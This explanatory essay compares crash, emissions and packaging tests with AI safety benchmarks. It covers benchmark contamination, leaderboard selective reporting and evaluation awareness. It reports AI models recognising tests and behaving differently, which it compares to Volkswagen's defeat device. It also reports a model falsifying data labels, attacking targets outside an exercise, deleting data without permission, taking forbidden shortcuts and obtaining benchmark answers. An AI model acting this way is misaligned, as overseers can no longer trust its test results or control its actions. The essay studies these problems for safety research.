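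Some airbags were dangerous for many children. Kahane (2006) explains why in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a study for NHTSA. An airbag has to fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before the occupant starts to move, and it needs plenty of gas to cushion a large adult without a seat belt. Some designs therefore burst out at very high pressure, which was dangerous for anyone within the first 5 to 8 cm of the bag's path. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always close to the bag, and braking before the crash could throw an older child without a belt against the dashboard. Short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. By October 1996, airbags were known to have killed 18 drivers in low-speed crashes, 15 of them women between about 142 and 165 cm tall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show*.

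By the end of 2005, NHTSA had recorded 264 people killed by airbags in crashes they would otherwise have survived, including 166 babies and children. NHTSA looked for these cases among crashes that changed the vehicle's speed by less than 40 km/h (25 mph). Passing a crash test at a higher speed was supposed to show that a car would protect people in these less severe crashes too. That reasoning was right for the car's structure, but the airbag added energy of its own, and the danger from that energy depended on how close a person sat to the airbag.

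Airbags also saved an estimated 16,905 lives up to the end of 2004, so the average result was excellent, but results differed greatly between groups. Among children aged 12 or under in front seats with the original airbags, Kahane counts 146 deaths caused by the airbag in low-speed crashes, equal to about 42 percent of the 351 deaths in frontal crashes overall. For drivers, the figure was about 0.3 percent.

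Laboratory simulations in the 1970s showed that an airbag could hurt somebody very close to it, yet in a 1980 report NHTSA still expected airbags to protect small children on balance. Engineers understood the hazard, but the regulator misjudged how often children would be that close to an airbag.

The theory helped NHTSA make airbags safer for children. In March 1997 it let manufacturers replace the crash test for unbelted dummies with a sled test that slowed the dummy more gradually, so that they could fit weaker airbags. The airbags' peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent. Over the same years, the rate at which airbags killed children in low-speed crashes was 83 percent lower in cars certified this way than in cars with the original bags, and the overall risk for adults did not change significantly. NHTSA had correctly predicted a reduction for children but underestimated its size,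 expecting 44 percent for those aged one to twelve.

In response to such cases, Stanovsky and colleagues say that they do not idealise product regulation, and that when a car or drug causes harm, scientists revise the causal theory and regulators revise the rules. Deep learning has no such theory to revise. The airbag's history supports their point about cars, because investigators could explain the deaths and work out a remedy. But it also shows that, even for a car, passing a test in one condition predicts performance in other conditions less reliably than the energy formula suggests.

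### Medicine bottles and nursery schools

Child-resistant packaging challenges their argument more directly. US law requires it for most prescription drugs and many household chemicals, and approval depends on whether children can open it in a test. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the test step by step.

In a test of child-resistant packaging, a tester takes two children at a time, aged 42 to 51 months, to a familiar place such as their nursery school, hands each a closed package and says, "Please try to open this for me." They get five minutes, during which they may talk, watch each other and bang the package on the floor. If either fails, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells any child who has not tried using their teeth that they can, and gives them five more minutes. For the package to pass, at least 85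 percent of children must fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent must still have failed by the end.

The first panel has 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 overall. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. The early limits are strict to allow for luck. A package that 15 percent of children could open in five minutes would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing with the first panel. Most packages are also tested on adults aged 50 to 70, because adults still need to be able to use them. At least 90 percent of these adults must manage to open and reclose the package.

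The procedure doesn't require a theory of how a four-year-old's fingers or mind work, yet the rule seems to have saved lives. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, studied how many American children under five died each year from swallowing oral prescription drugs between 1964 and 1992. He allowed for changes in how many drugs people took and for the long-term trend in child safety. From 1974, when the requirement began for these drugs, the death rate was about 45 percent lower than his model projected without it, which amounts to about 460 deaths prevented by 1992. The estimate depends on the projection, but the 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.85 to 1.95 fewer deaths per million children a year, is well above zero.

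Total poisoning deaths are harder to interpret. Bragg (2025), in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*, counts 216 deaths of children under five in 1972, 17 in 2018 and 90 in 2023. Narcotics and hallucinogens accounted for 66 of the 2023 deaths. That category can include illegal drugs, which don't come in approved bottles, so the recent rise does not show that the test has stopped working. Qin (2020), in *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018*, cautions that such counts don't show how many deaths better packaging could have prevented.

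The test works because it closely resembles the hazard. Children try to open a real bottle, and they get more encouragement than they would at home. They are also older than most of the children who get at medicines. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues (2020), in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, surveyed 4,496 callers to American poison centres and found that 72 percent of the cases involved children aged two or younger. The prediction therefore rests partly on the assumption that a two-year-old is unlikely to open a bottle that a four-year-old cannot. It also helps that children who work out how to open the bottle do not share the method online.

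The survey also found that in 51.5 percent of the cases with prescription drugs, somebody had already taken the pills out of their original packaging, often to put them in a weekly pill organiser. The panel of children had tested the original bottle, so the test result could not predict what would happen once the pills were removed from it. A company creates a similar problem when it adds its own instructions and tools to a well-tested model.

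### How far AI scores carry over

For AI, even small changes to a prompt can change the test result. In a later version of their paper, Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 requests based on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They phrased each request in 20 ways that kept the meaning but changed details such as capital letters or the polite words at the start. They gave every phrasing to 11 openly available models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst phrasing, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20.

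Some of that spread is probably luck. But when the researchers compared phrasings in pairs, a median of 11 out of 45 pairs differed significantly, and luck alone would produce about two. The models were small by current standards, so the scores of leading models may vary more or less than this.

A benchmark's result can depend more on how replies are scored than on the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which is the AI model and the instructions that decide whether a reply is unsafe, and ran every combination on 13 open models. When the models answered the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer judged 97 percent of the replies unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench,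 which looks for specific harmful details, judged only about 12 percent of the same replies unsafe.

Rankings were more stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every combination the researchers ranked, and two models whose makers had removed their refusals stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places and a medical one across six. A hospital or bank choosing between specialised models would therefore get the least reliable guidance from the rankings.

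Khan and Hadfield-Menell also examined *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If two benchmarks both measure a model's willingness to assist with fraud, they should rank models in a similar order on fraud, and their fraud results should match each other more closely than either benchmark's fraud results match its own results for another category, such as privacy. Only four of ten categories met this condition. The benchmarks agreed well on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but poorly on privacy, political campaigning and hate, where judgements depend more on context. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that regulators could standardise tests for some harms sooner than for others.

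Tests for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On one of them, R-Judge, a program could use an even simpler shortcut than the chatbot toy's. If it answered "unsafe" every time, it would score 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always warns catches every unsafe case, and a little over half of its warnings are correct.

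For many languages, there is no test score from which to predict a model's behaviour in use. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a Norwegian public body that has to choose between models and may find no safety benchmark for its language and field. The paper proposes ways to check that a makeshift test responds to the model's behaviour and not to noise, but cautions that passing these checks does not show that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services.

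Models that score well on benchmarks can still give unsafe answers in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A toymaker who wants a friendly bear might make the same change. The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

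Most of these studies compare one AI test with another. They show that scores often disagree, so the scores can't all be good predictions, but they don't show which score best predicts harm. To find that out, researchers would have to compare test results with injuries and deaths, as Rodgers did for medicine bottles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls research on measuring AI's effects in the real world immature and fragmented. Driverless cars are an exception, because police and insurers already count crashes.

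### Looking for a theory inside the model

If a causal theory of deep learning arrives, it will probably come from *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside models that had passed a test and tried to predict how the models would treat a new kind of input, a small version of what a certifier would need to do.

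Researchers trained 270 tiny models to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, as in "(())", while every invalid string broke both conditions. A model could therefore get every answer right either by counting the brackets or by checking how they nested. All 270 models scored at least 99 percent on new strings of the same kind.

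The researchers then used strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in an impossible order. The models now gave different answers. Some had learned to count brackets and accepted these strings, while others had learned the nesting rule and rejected them. A small third group used only the first bracket, a rule those models did not use on familiar strings, so no test with familiar strings, however long, could have revealed it. The experiment illustrates Stanovsky and colleagues' argument in a simple case where the right answer is known.

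Li and colleagues found a clue in the models' *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on. Using only familiar strings, they identified heads that detected where the nesting went wrong. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. A certifier could have used this to predict behaviour that no test had yet covered.

Li and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it is still far from a physical law like *F* = *ma*. The presence of certain heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, but those heads did not always cause it to do so. When the researchers switched off individual heads, they found that some had been working against the rule. Anyone who took the heads to be the rule's mechanism would therefore have misjudged the effect of changing the model. The researchers could also look for a pattern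 across hundreds of models trained on the same task, and a certifier of a large commercial model would have nothing comparable.

Later papers state the goal clearly, but meeting it remains difficult. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, proposes that an explanation of a model should predict its behaviour when testers break the possible shortcuts and leave the supposed mechanism intact. For the chatbot toy, testers would send messages about danger that don't contain the word "help". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting such failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from November, lists generalisation to new conditions among the field's open problems.

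### A gap of kind or of degree?

A test can predict behaviour well without a causal theory if it samples the real use, as it does for medicine bottles. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that without such a theory, people cannot be certain about deep learning "to any extent". The same reasoning works for an AI system with a narrow and stable use, such as a program that flags strokes on scans from known types of scanner. Such a system differs from ordinary products in degree, and developers can narrow the gap by using larger and more representative samples, fixing the method of marking, and counting failures after release. They also need the system to behave the same way under test as in use, which they cannot safely assume for models that can detect a test.

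The remedy that Stanovsky and colleagues propose leaves little room for this middle ground. They would require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, however well it scores, and warning labels like those on cigarettes for other uses. They list autonomous vehicles among the possible high-risk uses. Requiring a human driver in each vehicle would mean disregarding Waymo's record on city streets, though that record did not predict that its cars would drive into coned-off freeway lanes.

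That failure came from a difference in kind between the test and use. More samples of city streets would not have closed the gap, because they left out the conditions that caused the problem. A theory lets engineers reason about such conditions, as they do when they infer the results of a slower crash from those of a faster one, though the airbag case shows that they can still overlook something. Theory also guides repairs. NHTSA could explain why airbags killed children, predict that weaker ones would kill fewer, and check this with dummies before any family bought the new cars. A chatbot's developer can retrain it after a bad answer and confirm that it now handles that prompt, but cannot yet work out which similar prompts the retraining also fixed or whether it broke others.

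The gap between test results and behaviour in use matters more when more of a product's use lies outside the tests. For a medicine bottle, the untested situations are mostly pills moved to an organiser or left loose on a table. For a general-purpose model, they include most languages, most professions and every product that customers have yet to build. A standard modelled on the crash test would therefore have the least evidence behind it for general-purpose models, which is where governments would most like to use one.

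## Products that behave differently under test

NHTSA publishes the full specification of its crash test for child seats, down to the foam in the test bench's cushion. Manufacturers need these details to design a seat that passes, but they can also use them to see which weaknesses the test will miss. Fixing those weaknesses costs money and does not help the seat get certified.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began running a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers strengthened that corner, and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating again, though no carmaker had broken a rule. The institute began rating the passenger's side the following year.

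A maker can get a misleading test result by tuning a product to the test, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Sometimes the product behaves differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years.

### Volkswagen's diesels

A laboratory measures a car's exhaust while the car stands on rollers and a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and compared the readings with those expected in a test. On rollers, for example, the wheels can spin for minutes while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen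 oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

No standard laboratory test could expose this, because the test switched the controls on. Researchers discovered it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars built for America's stricter limits were clean on the road, and it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three of them. In 2013 the engineers connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes and drove the cars around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory.

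In December 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesels. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists affected cars from the 2009 model year onwards, so such cars had been passing the official test for more than six years.

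The European Union had been preparing on-road emissions tests since 2011. It made them compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, on country roads and on a motorway. The rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and the share of each type of road, but no fixed pattern of speeds that software could recognise. Road tests are more realistic than laboratory tests but less precise, because traffic and weather change from trip to trip and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment. Partly for that reason, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

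A car that exceeds the on-road limit fails whatever the reason, even if it has no software for detecting tests. In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 new diesel cars emitted about seven times Europe's limit on average in road driving. Some carmakers had set their emissions controls to work fully only in a narrow range of temperatures that included the laboratory temperature.

### Test questions in the training data

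The questions and answers for many AI benchmarks are on the web, and developers train their models on text from the web. A model trained on the test questions can reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, describes leaks of test questions into training data as likely even when developers act in good faith.

Leaked questions can raise scores a great deal. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the questions from six benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than the first. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent. Measured against the first copy, the leak produced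 more than half the third copy's improvement with about one-ninetieth of the data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked benchmark questions in four base models, which have finished their main training but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and in one of them reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a leak only if the whole question and its answer matched a test item that appeared nowhere in the input. By that measure, 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9 percent for DeepSeek's model and 7 percent for Tencent's.

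They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks and marked every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The recalculation moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. However, the search misses any question that a model memorised but did not write out.

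A marking scheme can leak too. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, one task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. A hidden program checks that each of the four voices stays within a range, using limits that are not in the instructions. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. A musician might guess them, but the model also stated apparently hidden rules in 9 of the 63 tasks that it worked on normally, while its predecessor did so in only one.

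Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions, for instance by training on similar ones. To check for this, the same researchers tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84 percent of the originals and 68 percent of the altered tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 76 to 63 percent. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain part of the drop. The rest seems to come from tuning to the test, as with the SUVs that did well only when the institute hit them on the driver's side.

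An agent with web access can come across the answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The test's answers had spread through papers and blog posts. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

### The best of many attempts

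Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings *R*, from which anyone can calculate the chance that model A beats model B:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each model a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64 percent.

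The formula assumes that the published ratings are a fair sample, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Luck probably inflates the highest of many ratings, and in the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. They also entered models on the real site and found that submitting several variants helped even when the variants were identical.

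Some of the gain from private testing can be real, since a company that tries ten variants may find a better model. The site's operators replied that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a rival chooses to submit more models. That answers a complaint about fairness between companies, but a reader of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a company tried to get its score.

The model on the leaderboard was also sometimes different from the one on offer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. European type approval is meant to prevent this kind of swap.

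Medicine partly addresses selective reporting by requiring companies to register many clinical trials publicly, so outsiders can notice when a result never appears. An AI standard could similarly require developers to declare every version they tested. This would work best if the organisation running the test counted the versions itself, because a developer can run a published benchmark in private as often as it likes.

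### Models that can tell when they are being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. The researchers asked the models to make this distinction, and a model may not make it unprompted.

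A simple classifier trained on models' internal activity can also separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

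A certifier mainly needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran it through six simulated scenarios. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure for Astra rose to 51 percent at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

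Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises on a simulated network. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the prohibition was clearer. Astra often reasoned that the network might be simulated, which it was. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the result is weak evidence of what it would do on real networks. The institute does not yet know whether Astra is this selective. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

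In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

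An informal experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The two findings may be compatible, because the line stated what the test was for as well as that it was a test. However, the experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

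When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's report does not estimate how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

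### A defeat device that nobody built

American and European law both ban *defeat devices*, design features that sense a car's driving conditions and weaken its emissions controls in normal use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote theirs deliberately, and investigators could find it in the car's software. Evaluation awareness, however, can arise without anyone intending it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a finding that, during training aimed only at improving its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded. OpenAI also saw such reasoning increase slightly over Astra's training. This is probably because much of a model's training consists of scored tasks, which reward any habit that helps the model work out what will score well.

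A rule against deliberate cheating does not cover a model like this, because no one cheated. A limit on behaviour in real use would cover it, as Europe's on-road limit does for cars. But somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's advice was acceptable, whereas technicians can measure nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre. The size and direction of the gap between test and real use are also harder to predict for AI. Volkswagen's software always made the cars cleaner in the laboratory, so regulators knew road emissions could only be worse. Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction, so a regulator can't just subtract a safety margin from every AI score.

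### Secret questions and open standards

The obvious remedy for leaks is to keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that benchmark authors hold some questions back. But people expect a standard to be open. A child seat maker can run the published crash test before selling a seat, and if a government laboratory fails the seat, the maker can repeat the test and dispute the result. An AI developer whose model fails on secret questions can't check whether a question was ambiguous or the stored answer was wrong. Outside researchers can't check either, and a developer that passes may have been privately shown the questions in advance.

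*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that withholding test questions makes independent verification harder. It proposes publishing the questions in a form that can be used to test models but not to train them. If that worked reliably, it would remove much of the conflict between keeping questions secret and letting others verify results. It is still a proposal, and a standards body would need to be confident that developers could not undo the protection.

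The rules of Europe's on-road emissions test are public, but nobody knows the exact drive in advance. An AI standard could make a similar compromise by publishing the subjects, languages, marking criteria and method for writing questions, while keeping the questions themselves secret until after the test. The testers would then publish the old questions and write new ones, as many school examination boards do each year. They would have to make each set about equally hard, or the same model could pass in spring and fail in autumn. They would also need to run the model on computers the developer does not control, or trust the developer not to keep the questions it receives.

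Even perfectly secret questions do little about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its questions.

### Tests made from real use

A test that closely resembles real use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one such test. The developer takes real conversations and removes identifying details. The new model then continues each conversation from a chosen point, and the developer checks its replies for misbehaviour.

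OpenAI used this approach on 54,218 of its own internal coding tasks before it released Astra. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simulation was imperfect because another AI model stood in for the tools and computer systems Astra would have used. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic and 41 percent in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

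Examining a model's internals can help when the model recognises a test without saying so. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers damped patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on treating the situation as a test. This is the nearest AI equivalent of disconnecting a defeat device and measuring the exhaust again, but it is cruder because damping those patterns may disturb other behaviour. An outside certifier would also need deep access to the model to do it.

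Checks after release do not have to imitate real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and after release, and with audits in which testers look for failures. Monitoring after release can reveal behaviour that no test provoked, but only once it has occurred with real users.

It also leaves most of the evidence with the developer. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real users' private conversations. The engineers from West Virginia could expose Volkswagen because anyone with a car and the right instruments can measure its exhaust on a public road. Independent researchers can use a chatbot too, but they see only the conversations they start, which the model may recognise as tests.

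## What AI testing standards require, and the missing pass mark

Even if no model could memorise or recognise a test, somebody would still have to decide which results are good enough. American car regulators do this by publishing limits, but the main AI testing standards contain none. They mostly cover how companies should organise, carry out and record their testing.

### Limits for the head, chest and legs

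Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 covers frontal crashes. A laboratory runs the car into a rigid wall with dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), cars certified to the most recent requirements must protect belted dummies at any speed up to 56 km/h, and unbelted ones at any speed from 32 to 40 km/h. These are the pass marks:

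| Part of the body | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head injury criterion (HIC), over at most 15 milliseconds | 700 |
| Neck | Force and bending combined | 1.0 |
| Chest | Acceleration, apart from spikes totalling 3 milliseconds | 60 *g* |
| Chest | Compression of the breastbone towards the spine | 63 mm |
| Upper leg | Force along each leg | 2,250 pounds (about 10 kilonewtons) |

A car has to meet every limit in a crash test. If the dummy's chest is compressed by 64 mm, the car fails, however low its head injury criterion (HIC) score. But when someone averages an AI model's benchmark scores, a good result on one benchmark can make up for a poor result on another.

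The limit for the neck adds two measurements together, because a neck that is being stretched tolerates less bending:

$$N=\frac{F}{F_c}+\frac{M}{M_c}\le 1.0$$

*F* is the force along the neck, *M* is the bending moment, and the critical values below them depend on the direction of the load. For stretching combined with backward bending, the critical values are 6,806 newtons and 135 newton metres. A force of 3,000 newtons with a moment of 60 newton metres gives about 0.89, which passes. The same force with a moment of 90 newton metres gives 1.11, and the car fails, although the force is well below its separate limit of 4,170 newtons.

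The rule also covers cars whose sensors recognise only human occupants, which would stop the airbag from working in a test with a dummy. The manufacturer of such a car must give NHTSA the information and equipment to override the sensors.

### Where the numbers come from

Researchers can't injure volunteers to find out how much force a chest can take, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence, as Eppinger, Sun and colleagues explain in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (1999), an NHTSA report. Volunteers go through only harmless impacts. Cadavers can go through harmful ones, but they have no muscle tension and their tissue has begun to decay. Animals are alive, but their anatomy is different. Reconstructions of real crashes involve living people, but investigators have to estimate the forces.

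The HIC is based on experiments from the 1950s, in which researchers measured the impacts that cracked the skulls of cadavers. They used these as a rough substitute for the impacts that injure a living brain, relying on the observation that 80 percent of patients with concussion also had a cracked skull. Later researchers turned the results into a curve and then a formula, which NHTSA adopted in the early 1970s. In 1999 it was still the only head injury measure in wide use.

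For the chest, NHTSA had 71 newer crash tests with human surrogates such as cadavers. The researchers sorted the outcomes by whether the injuries were serious on a standard medical scale, then used *logistic regression*, a statistical method that estimates the chance of an outcome from a measurement *x*:

$$P(\text{serious injury})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta x)}}$$

The computer calculates the values of α and β that best fit the test results. The resulting curve gives the risk of injury at each level of, say, chest compression.

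The curve does not show how much risk to accept. Carmakers recommended a compression limit of 64 mm, which meant a 5 percent chance of a severe chest injury by their own method. NHTSA proposed 63 mm, down from the existing 76 mm. Its researchers had found that acceleration and compression combined predicted injuries better than either alone, but manufacturers disputed the data, and the agency kept separate limits for the two measures until it had more data.

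NHTSA also considered how many cars would fail. In 1986 it looked at calculating the HIC over no more than 17 milliseconds instead of an unlimited period. In the tests then available, this would have cut the failure rate from 46 to 35 percent, so the agency refused to shorten the period that far without also lowering the limit of 1,000, and chose 36 milliseconds. Its 1999 proposal shortened the period to 15 milliseconds and lowered the limit to 700. For a steady impact lasting 15 milliseconds, that reduced the permitted head acceleration from about 85 *g* to 74 *g*.

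The researchers had little evidence on children, so they scaled the adult limit to a child's size and tissue strength and applied engineering judgement. They arrived at an HIC of 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old.

So these pass marks rest on crude stand-ins and compromise as well as measurement. But each has a known connection to injury, and a public agency chose it after manufacturers, safety advocates and others had commented. Private standards had a smaller part. Laboratories follow a recommended practice from SAE, an engineering society, to clean up the signal from the dummy's sensors, but NHTSA sets the limit. Like SAE, ISO and IEC cannot make law, so it would be unfair to expect them to set limits for AI, but they could standardize how the measurements are made.

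### What the AI documents oblige a company to do

Some AI standards only define terms. The main one, ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines *ground truth*, the stored answer against which testers mark a system, and notes that this answer need not match the real world. For the tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Belgium, the stored answers might be managers' past hiring decisions. A tool that matches those decisions 95 percent of the time could be repeating the managers' prejudices.

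ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits its own work and corrects what it finds. A certificate shows that an auditor found this management system in place, not that the company's AI products work well, for example that a hiring tool ranks people accurately.

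ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), known as TS 42119-2, is the closest thing to a general standard for AI testing. It applies an older series of software testing standards to AI. The company identifies its system's risks, picks tests that suit them, and plans and records the work as the older series prescribes. The document describes tests of data quality and of models, and measures of how much of the system the tests have covered. If the maker of the hiring tool lists unfair treatment of career gaps as a risk and tests for it, and a competitor judges that risk to be small and tests for it less, both could still be following the standard.

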